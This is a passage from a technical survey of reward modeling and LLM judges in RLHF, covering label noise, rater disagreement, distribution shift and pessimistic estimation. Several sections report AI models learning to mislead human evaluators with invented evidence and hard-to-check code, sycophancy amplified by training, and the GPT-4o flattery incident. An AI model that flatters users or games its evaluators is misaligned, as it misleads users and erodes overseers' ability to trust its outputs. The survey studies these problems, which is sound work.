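Tests of position and length bias check that a verdict stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A judge that gave every output the same score would pass them all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of relevant edits that change it. These are the two halves of what the paper calls construct validity, meaning that a judge responds to the quality it is supposed to measure.

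The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Given the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin, for example, an edit might extend it to all basins or delete "may." Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim stronger than the evidence allowed, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority read as intended.

The seven judges graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that its verdicts stayed the same for at least 90% of irrelevant edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed for only 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict for 56% of relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (38%) than when it made a claim express more certainty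 (26%), and they changed only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge such as "may".

The results may not apply to the strongest judges, since all seven models were small or inexpensive. A strict cutoff lowers sensitivity because it ignores small changes in the grade. The abstract reports that asking a model to write accurately affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but the researchers acknowledge later in the paper that they did not measure this.

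Chen and colleagues also show why ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure. A simple classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. It isn't clear whether people liked those features or better answers tended to have them. Either way, a judge can predict held-out labels, and so satisfy the second premise on a benchmark, without responding to the quality that people were asked to judge.

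### Turning a judge into a program

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) presents ExecJudges, a method in which a language model writes programs to grade how relevant documents are to a search topic. For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the official grading guidelines and writes three short Python programs, which then grade every document without further help from a language model. If the query asks when the Salvation Army was founded, for example, a program checks whether a passage concerns the organization, states the founding date, and is mainly about that question. A fixed formula turns the results of these checks into a grade from 0 to 3, and the method averages the three programs' grades and rounds down.

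The researchers measured agreement with professional assessors using Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. On a 2022 collection of short passages, the programs scored 0.55 without labels from the topic and 0.70 with 16 labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the documents directly, scored 0.54 without labels and 0.59 with 16. On Robust04, a collection of longer documents, the programs scored 0.39 and 0.42, below Sonnet's 0.48 and 0.47.

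The researchers chose the 16 labels to represent every grade rather than sampling them at random. Choosing labels this way requires knowing the grades in advance. In earlier tests, labels for the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest made little difference.

Writing the programs costs 17 to 49 cents per topic, which is cheaper than using Sonnet once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents. The programs therefore suit search, where one topic may have thousands of documents, better than training on many different prompts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to a prompt at a time, so at similar prices a program for each prompt would pay for itself only after at least a dozen passes over the prompts.

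The programs are easy to inspect but can be very literal. For the query "what is cold bridging," they rejected a passage that explained the idea without using the phrase. A policy trained with such programs as its reward could presumably learn to insert the expected words. Agichtein and colleagues raise a similar concern, that people might tune search systems to published programs, but do not test it.

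### Can a judge do without human labels?

A developer can prompt a judge for a new task without collecting any human labels, but as with Constitutional AI, the judge's standard for a good answer still comes from text and, usually, labels that people produced earlier. Zheng and colleagues attribute the close match between judges and people to the judges' earlier training on human feedback. Even the ExecJudges programs that used no labels from their own topic relied on guidelines written by people, a few labeled passages from other topics, and the proportion of documents that human assessors had given each grade.

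It may be reasonable not to count that earlier judgment as part of a single project's human effort, since the same general model serves many tasks, but it may not be enough on its own. Ye and Benton's judge had only the expert's instructions and recovered well under half of the possible gain. Reference answers made checklists more useful in the medical experiments, and in ExecJudges more than half the benefit of 16 labels came from the first four. General training seems to give a judge a rough standard, which a little task-specific human judgment can improve considerably.

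A language model's judgments are also difficult to audit. If the people who labeled the model's training data rewarded confident answers, the model may well do the same when used as a judge. The developer using the judge has usually never seen those labels, so cannot check or correct them.

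## Errors in the labels themselves

The case for amortization assumes that labels reflect what people want. Researchers often call every departure from this assumption "noise", but the word covers three different problems. A tired labeler may click the wrong button at random. Two attentive labelers may want different things. Most labelers may also make the same mistake, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident. Collecting more labels works well against random slips, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most labelers share.

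### Random slips

Suppose careful people would prefer summary A to summary B with probability p, and labelers record the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the pair. A wins a comparison if the labeler prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and slips:

recorded preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If each label is flipped with probability e = 0.2, a 95% preference becomes 77% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. Every preference moves toward 50%, but none crosses it as long as e is below 0.5, so a reward model can still rank the summaries correctly with enough labels.

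Label errors do more damage to the sizes of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 95% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94, and a 77% preference to only 1.21. Since no recorded preference can exceed 80%, no pair can show a gap above ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however bad the losing summary is. KL-penalized training depends on these sizes, so label errors leave the worst outputs with rewards that are too high.

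Slips also make labels less informative. They multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, while the chance variation in A's share of n labels stays at roughly 0.5/√n. The developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to tell the lead from chance as reliably as without slips. That is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1, four times at e = 0.25, and 25 times at e = 0.4.

Asking the same person the same question twice helps estimate how often people slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer drew on stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If slips are independent and occur at rate e, two choices match with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% implies e = 0.2. The match rate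 was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, which implies slip rates of about 15% and 29%. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators struggled to stay consistent when comparing complex, high-quality answers, so labeling errors probably become more common as a policy improves.

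Researchers usually simulate labeling errors by swapping the labels of a random share of pairs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also tested making flips more likely when the options were nearly tied, which it describes as more realistic. These flips should do less damage, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people will disagree on near-ties.

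Reward models tolerate moderate amounts of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Corrupting all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance. A random replacement often matches the original label, so 25% corruption probably reversed about an eighth of the labels.

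*RLTHF* measured how label errors affect the trained policy. The researchers reversed the labels that their reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness) and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. They then used DPO to train policies on the original and modified versions of each dataset. For both datasets, the policy trained on the modified version improved more over its starting point, so the reversals apparently corrected more errors than they introduced.

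Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Many of these are probably not slips, but if they all were, and the slips were independent, it would take about twenty HH-RLHF labels to provide as much information as one clean label.

### When people want different things

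*TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, higher than the 60% to 75% it cites as a reference point. An agreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from differences in taste.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why labelers disagree, using two datasets with several labels for each pair of answers. Even after they set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, labelers favored different answers on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.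 Errors in the answers were a cause in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. That may be too strong, because they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the labelers again. A labeler with no settled view on length might choose the long answer one day and the short one another day, as participants in the three-day test often did.

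Collecting more labels does not resolve real disagreement between users. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each user chooses the kind they prefer 95% of the time. Short answers then win 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, of comparisons. A single reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36, in favor of short answers, the same gap it would learn if every user found the two kinds almost equally good.

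Training then amplifies this small gap. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by e³·⁶, or about 38. A policy that started out giving short and long answers equally often would end up giving short ones 97% of the time, so the 40% of users who prefer long answers would almost never get them.

The same 59% would result if everyone preferred short answers 95% of the time and labelers recorded the wrong choice 40% of the time. With one anonymous label per pair, a developer cannot tell whether a large minority has a different preference or labelers are making many mistakes.

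Standard reward models also tend to hide the disagreement. Developers commonly train on the majority vote, which discards the minority's labels. When Zhang and colleagues did this with MultiPref, the reward model favored one answer about as strongly when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual label made the model's preferences weaker overall, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

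Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of patients slightly prefer a joke in a medical answer and 40% find it deeply upsetting. The answer with the joke wins most comparisons, even if leaving the joke out would be better for patients on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when labelers differ in ways that aren't in the model's input, preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, which depends on how often each output beats the alternatives. This tends to give too little weight to strong likes and dislikes.

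A reward model could predict a range of rewards for each output, with a wide range marking a divisive answer. Zhang and colleagues trained such models and improved the detection of pairs that annotators disagree on by 0.16 in AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that a separate range for each output does not record who holds which view. The people who want short answers about cooking may be the same people who want them about taxes, and a policy could use that to serve them consistently. The paper proposes learning several reward functions for hidden groups instead. With either method, the developer still has to decide whether the policy should satisfy the majority, avoid upsetting anyone, or ask users what they want.

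### Errors that most labelers share

Averaging labels removes the part of an error that differs between labelers, but not the part they share. Suppose summary A is better than summary B by a reward gap of 0.5, but B sounds more confident and labelers add 1 to its score for that. They then prefer B by 0.5, so a single label is wrong 62% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 labelers would be wrong 99% of the time.

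A reward model trained on such labels adds the bonus for confidence to every output it scores, including outputs no person has seen. Even a small bonus can change the policy a lot. If labelers choose the more confident of two equally good summaries 55% of the time, the learned bonus is 0.2. With β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of a confident summary by 7.4, so a policy that sounded confident half the time before training would sound confident 88% of the time afterward.

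Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that stressful working conditions could shift many labelers' preferences in the same direction, perhaps toward emotionally validating answers. Ordinary quality checks would miss this error because the labelers would still agree with one another. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis, but there is no evidence yet that such a shift has affected a model.

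The evidence on length and style is better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) had ten language models predict the HH-RLHF labels, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four simple features, including length and whether the answer was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. The improvement doesn't show that labelers were wrong to favor those features, since a longer answer may also be more helpful. Length is also partly a matter of taste, as the necklace example suggests.

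Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, is a clearer case of error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

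Best-of-n selection from an ordinary policy then made answers more sycophantic as n grew on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models favored the truth on most questions, but selection increased sycophancy on a large minority. The theory also implies that a policy that almost never agrees with false claims is fairly safe, because weak optimization has little agreement to amplify.

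Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a user with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that confirms it, while an independent labeler may not share the belief.

### Training that makes evaluation harder

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on imperfect human approval teaches a model to persuade people rather than to be right. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs.

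For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

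The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced the work, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Both versions answered the same 250 questions for each task.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
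|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. Once a model had been trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

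The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading task, they invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In a control experiment that rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

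The models were small, and evaluators with several hours would presumably have caught more mistakes. The experiment also doesn't isolate errors in the labels, since reward models can make mistakes too. But the models had learned to exploit weaknesses that human evaluators shared. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that a few fresh labels can repair failures. If evaluators approve 65% or 70% of wrong answers, fresh labels from the same people would reinforce the behavior developers want to remove.

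### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A version of this happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used every week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

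OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

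OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favorable response and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had recognized the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

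The trial measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to detecting errors in that feedback. ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own questions, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Still, a few experienced testers had noticed something that did not show up in a much larger number of quick ratings. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

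### What the remedies can fix

Collecting several labels for the same pair mainly helps correct slips. If labelers slip independently 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German, an expert's labels matched the crowd's majority more closely than those of individual crowdworkers (κ of 0.73 versus 0.65). For training, the developer usually gains more by labeling new pairs. By the earlier formula, three labels on different pairs, with a 20% slip rate, are together worth 1.08 clean labels, while a majority label from three labelers on one pair is worth only 0.63. Repetition makes more sense for test sets, where each answer has to be reliable. It can also reveal disagreement if the developer records who gave each label.

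Expert raters can correct shared errors that come from a lack of knowledge, but they may disagree with one another. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who labeled each MultiPref item disagreed half the time. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the pairs still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as evidence that the choice of labelers changes the labels, but accidental errors alone could produce a similar number. If two people each make such errors 20% of the time, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time. When two such pairs each agree internally, they contradict each other 11% of the time, even if all four people want the same thing.

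Clearer instructions reduce disagreement about what the task is. After *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved its instructions, the share of comparisons without conflict among its expert labelers rose from 63% to 75%.

Noise-aware losses correct for slips during training. Write L for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L′ for the loss with the label reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the robust version as

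loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e).

If a share e of the labels are flipped at random, a corrected loss can match, on average, the loss that clean labels would give. This restores the gaps between reward scores that labeling errors had shrunk. The developer still needs more labels, because the correction doesn't recover the information lost to those errors. At e = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the correction formula divides by zero. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair.

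These methods can do harm when the disagreement they treat as noise is not random. In the example of short and long answers, a developer who set e to 0.4 would estimate a 95% preference for short answers and count most of the minority's real preferences as errors. If most labelers reward flattery, a method that looks for unusual labels may mark the honest ones as mistakes. Reversing labels that conflict with a reward model's predictions, as in *RLTHF*, carries the same risk.

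Help from a model is more promising for errors that labelers share because they have limited time or knowledge. A model can write tests for a program, look for flaws in an argument, or debate another model in front of the labeler. But Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of such help have tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. A labeler who relies on the model may also adopt its biases.

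If the developer knows about a shared error, it may be easier to correct the reward than the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a response endorses a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognizes both the user's belief and the model's agreement with it. Agreement can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

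## Accuracy on outputs nobody rated

Suppose labelers have compared thousands of summaries, all shorter than 50 words. Two reward models fitted to these comparisons give identical scores to every summary under 50 words. On longer summaries, one model lowers its score as the padding increases and the other raises it. A developer who holds back a tenth of the comparisons as a test will find the two models equally accurate, because the test also contains only short summaries. A larger test set collected in the same way won't reveal the difference either. But if the policy begins to write 80-word summaries, the two models will push it in opposite directions.

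A good result on held-out labels therefore supports the second premise only for outputs like the rated ones. For other outputs, the comparisons don't determine the score, which depends on how the network happens to generalize. This is a problem even if training doesn't push outputs toward the reward model's errors.

### Coverage and distribution shift

Labels cover an output if they include enough comparisons of similar outputs to determine how it should score. Coverage depends on variety as well as number, so a million comparisons of short summaries may cover long ones no better than a thousand do. Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs people labeled and those the reward model must score, and it reduces accuracy most where coverage is poor. It can come from new prompts, new kinds of output or new standards of judgment.

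Rewording a prompt usually lowers a reward model's accuracy only slightly, but a new task can lower it a lot. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a reward model that scores a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the model's accuracy at ranking pairs by only 0.2 percentage points. When the model was trained to judge drawer opening and then had to judge drawer closing, its accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, about chance. The training set was small, and a larger one might have taught the model more about drawers in general.

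A new policy can produce unfamiliar outputs even for familiar prompts. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict whether an AI agent would succeed, given a record of the agent's work. On runs by agents it had trained on, the model reached an AUROC of about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. On runs by an unfamiliar agent, it reached 0.795 after training on one other agent's runs and 0.835 after training on two other agents' runs. All the agents had worked on the same tasks, so the improvement came from the variety of agents. On benchmarks left out of training, the model did no better than its untrained version, however many benchmarks it had trained on.

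Training a judge in some domains may likewise do little to improve its accuracy in others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained generative judges in three specialist domains and tested them on ordinary chat. The paper's method raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.0%, while standard reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains lowered it to 58.1%.

Changing the standard of judgment creates a different problem, because the same output may then deserve a different score. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would still have been wrong about some outputs in the evaluation, and more comparisons under the old instructions would not have helped.

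Prediction can work well on new tasks if the standard for judging answers stays the same. *MemReward* (2026) predicted whether answers were correct by linking each new question to similar ones from ten benchmarks, using true labels for 20% of the data. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, policies trained with these predictions scored within 0.23 and 0.75 points of policies trained entirely on true labels. "Correct" means much the same thing on all of these benchmarks, which presumably made correctness easier to predict than people's preferences.

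Average accuracy can also hide large errors on particular kinds of cases. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models that process images and text on rating robots' progress in videos from 1 to 5. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.81 points on average but by only 0.31 on one group of videos, so they must have been considerably worse on others. A Google model trained on robotics data ranked 11th overall, with an average error of 0.91.

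### Causal confusion

A reward model may learn a feature that accompanies quality in the rated data without contributing to it. Researchers call this causal confusion, and it causes errors on outputs where the feature no longer accompanies quality.

Suppose people choose summaries for their accuracy, and the more accurate summary is also the longer one in 95% of the rated pairs. If the labelers make no mistakes, a reward model that scores only length will predict 95% of held-out labels. On a new set of posts where length and accuracy are unrelated, it will be right half the time. Scoring by length and scoring by accuracy give different choices in only 5% of the rated pairs, so only those pairs can correct the model. In a set of 20,000 comparisons, that is about a thousand pairs. That might be enough, but a model that already scores by length can predict at most 5% more of the labels by learning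 a more complicated rule. If labelers also make mistakes, those thousand pairs may be hard to distinguish from labeling errors.

The relationship between length and preference varies between real datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset about responsible behavior. A reward model that had learned to favor length from the first dataset would do worse than chance on the second. This may be because a long answer often gives more help with a harmless request but may give more dangerous detail in response to a harmful one.

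### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on other datasets in the same broad category, helpfulness or harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of labels that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted correctly after training on the original labels of each helpfulness dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
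|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

On every dataset, models trained on a different dataset did between 4 and 12 percentage points worse than the model trained on that dataset's own labels. The model trained on HelpSteer3 had the best result on its own data and the worst on Anthropic's, so a developer who tested it only on held-out HelpSteer3 labels would have badly overestimated its accuracy on Anthropic's data.

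The study mainly tested weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels. The researchers trained a small reward model on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger one on those labels. On familiar data, the larger model was on average only 1.0 point less accurate than one trained on the original labels. On unfamiliar data, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target dataset. Training the larger model on the original labels would still have left a gap of 5.2 points, so the change of dataset did much more harm than the use of a small model's labels.

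To reduce the gap, Le and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. They suspected that fine-tuning was replacing generally useful features with features specific to one dataset. The penalty lowered the average gap on unfamiliar data from 6.4 points to 5.5. But a large model trained this way on HelpSteer3 correctly predicted only 56.8% of Anthropic's labels, compared with 59.4% for the small model used to train it.

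These gaps reflect differences between the datasets as well as prediction errors. Preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 389 in HelpSteer3, and the datasets differ in their prompts and labeling rules. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. A reward model that disagrees with Anthropic's labelers may therefore still correctly predict what HelpSteer3's labelers would have said. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Either way, a developer cannot assume that labels collected for one project will work for another.

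The small model may also have to label data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. A small classifier trained on clean images labeled distorted ones, and a larger model learned from its labels. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the larger model was less accurate than the small one. The researchers got better results by using several small models and letting the larger one learn how much weight to give each, starting with examples on which all the small models agreed. This method relies on at least some of the small models being right, since a mistake they all make would also look like agreement.

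### Training new agents on a finished reward model

A developer who wants to spread the cost of labels over several training runs needs a reward model that can train more than one policy. Ibarz and colleagues found that a frozen reward model sometimes failed to train a new Atari agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the problem in simpler settings, where a program used the true reward to generate the comparisons.

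One setting was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An agent trained against the reward model while the program compared clips of its behavior. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from random starting points. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. When the original agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. Each setting had ten reward models, with five new agents trained on each, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the result.

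A likely explanation is that with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed the robot running well, while with 1 million they covered a wider range of skill. A new agent begins by flailing, and a reward model trained mainly on good running may not score its early improvements correctly. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect of longer training in their other, simpler environments.

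One of those had two rooms, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom left that room, so few comparisons covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave high scores to places in it. New agents trained on a single reward model had erratic results, and many earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The five models had made different errors where they lacked data, and averaging reduced those errors. Averaging barely changed the original agents' performance, so a developer who watched only those agents would have seen no reason to average.

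Language models may be less exposed to this failure because a new policy usually starts from a model that already writes competently, often the same one whose outputs people labeled. InstructGPT's reward model was used to train policies of three sizes. Still, a developer who plans to reuse a reward model should test it by training a new policy, because the original policy's success is weak evidence that the reward model will work for another.

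### What the theory guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that fitting a reward model the usual way, by maximum likelihood (making the recorded choices as probable as possible), can lead to a bad policy no matter how many labels there are. They proved that in one problem with four possible actions, always taking the action the model scores highest earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, for any number of comparisons.

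A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose answer A is the best, and labelers have compared it with answer B thousands of times but with answer C only once. C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, so under the Bradley-Terry model it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, the likelihood keeps rising as C's score does, so the fitted model gives C the highest score allowed. The policy then always chooses C and loses 1 point of reward. The average loss is at least 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B will not reduce it.

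Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic estimate avoids this. It takes the lowest reward that is reasonably consistent with the data, which in effect subtracts a large amount from the scores of answers that the comparisons cover poorly. C would lose most of its score, and A very little. With high probability, the resulting policy satisfies

shortfall ≤ C₀ × κ × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n].

The shortfall is how much less true reward the policy gets than the best policy. Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The coverage term κ is small if the comparisons contain good evidence about the best policy's answers, and can be very large otherwise. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. If κ is ten times larger, the same guarantee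 takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

The labels need to cover only the kinds of answers the best policy would give. If they don't, pessimism may steer the policy away from excellent answers just because nobody rated anything like them.

The guarantee also assumes that labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. For a language model, the second assumption would mean training only the last layer and assuming that the layers below already represent everything the reward depends on. Developers usually train the other layers too. Nobody can compute the pessimistic estimate exactly for a neural network, and the KL penalty is a crude substitute for it.

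The shortfall is also called regret. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with large regret when the distribution shifts. They did not show that this usually happens. Their analysis assumes a known limit on the reward model's error. Such a limit may not help much, because a flaw as rare as the invented detail in one summary in a thousand adds very little to the average error, yet a policy that produces it every time would do badly.

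### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

Ackermann and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model to the current policy without buying labels. A reward model that cannot represent people's judgments exactly has to compromise, and ordinary fitting makes it most accurate on the starting policy's outputs. Even unlimited labels on those outputs would not make it as accurate as possible on the current policy's. The researchers therefore multiplied the loss for each comparison by

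weight = [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)].

A comparison between two summaries counts six times as much as before if training has tripled the probability of one and doubled that of the other, and a quarter as much if training has halved both. The developer trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model with the new weights, and continues training. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the time of the refit instead of from the original policy.

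A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. On Reddit posts, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 63% of the time after ordinary training and 74% after training with two refits. A Qwen policy improved from 81% to 90%. On short chatbot requests, the gains were only about three points.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the reweighting. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons could dominate the fit, so in the language experiments the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so most comparisons count almost equally. In a test with one run of each version, ordinary training beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.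 Much of the gain may therefore have come from letting the policy move further, although weakening the penalty in ordinary training did not match the full method.

Reweighting also needs labeled examples that resemble the current policy's outputs. Formally, the starting policy must be able to produce everything the current one does. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible output some probability, but in practice that probability may be far too small. The researchers had 278,496 labeled pairs, or about 557,000 summaries. If the current policy writes mostly in a style that the starting policy used once in a million summaries, the data probably contain one example or none, and reweighting can't make up for the missing comparisons. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight rises from 1 to 10, the same guarantee requires about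 100 times as many comparisons.

Another approach is to add new outputs with assumed labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, paired its new answers with its old ones, and refitted the reward model on the assumption that the new answers were better. After another round of policy training, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, had risen from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model.

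This covers the new outputs but adds no information about what people think of them. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the old reward model strongly favors the old answer, and they use the same model to choose which version of the policy to keep. If that model has missed a decline in quality, the assumed labels will train the next reward model to score the decline as an improvement. Detecting that would take human judgments of the new answers.

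## Why errors grow when a policy is optimized against a reward model

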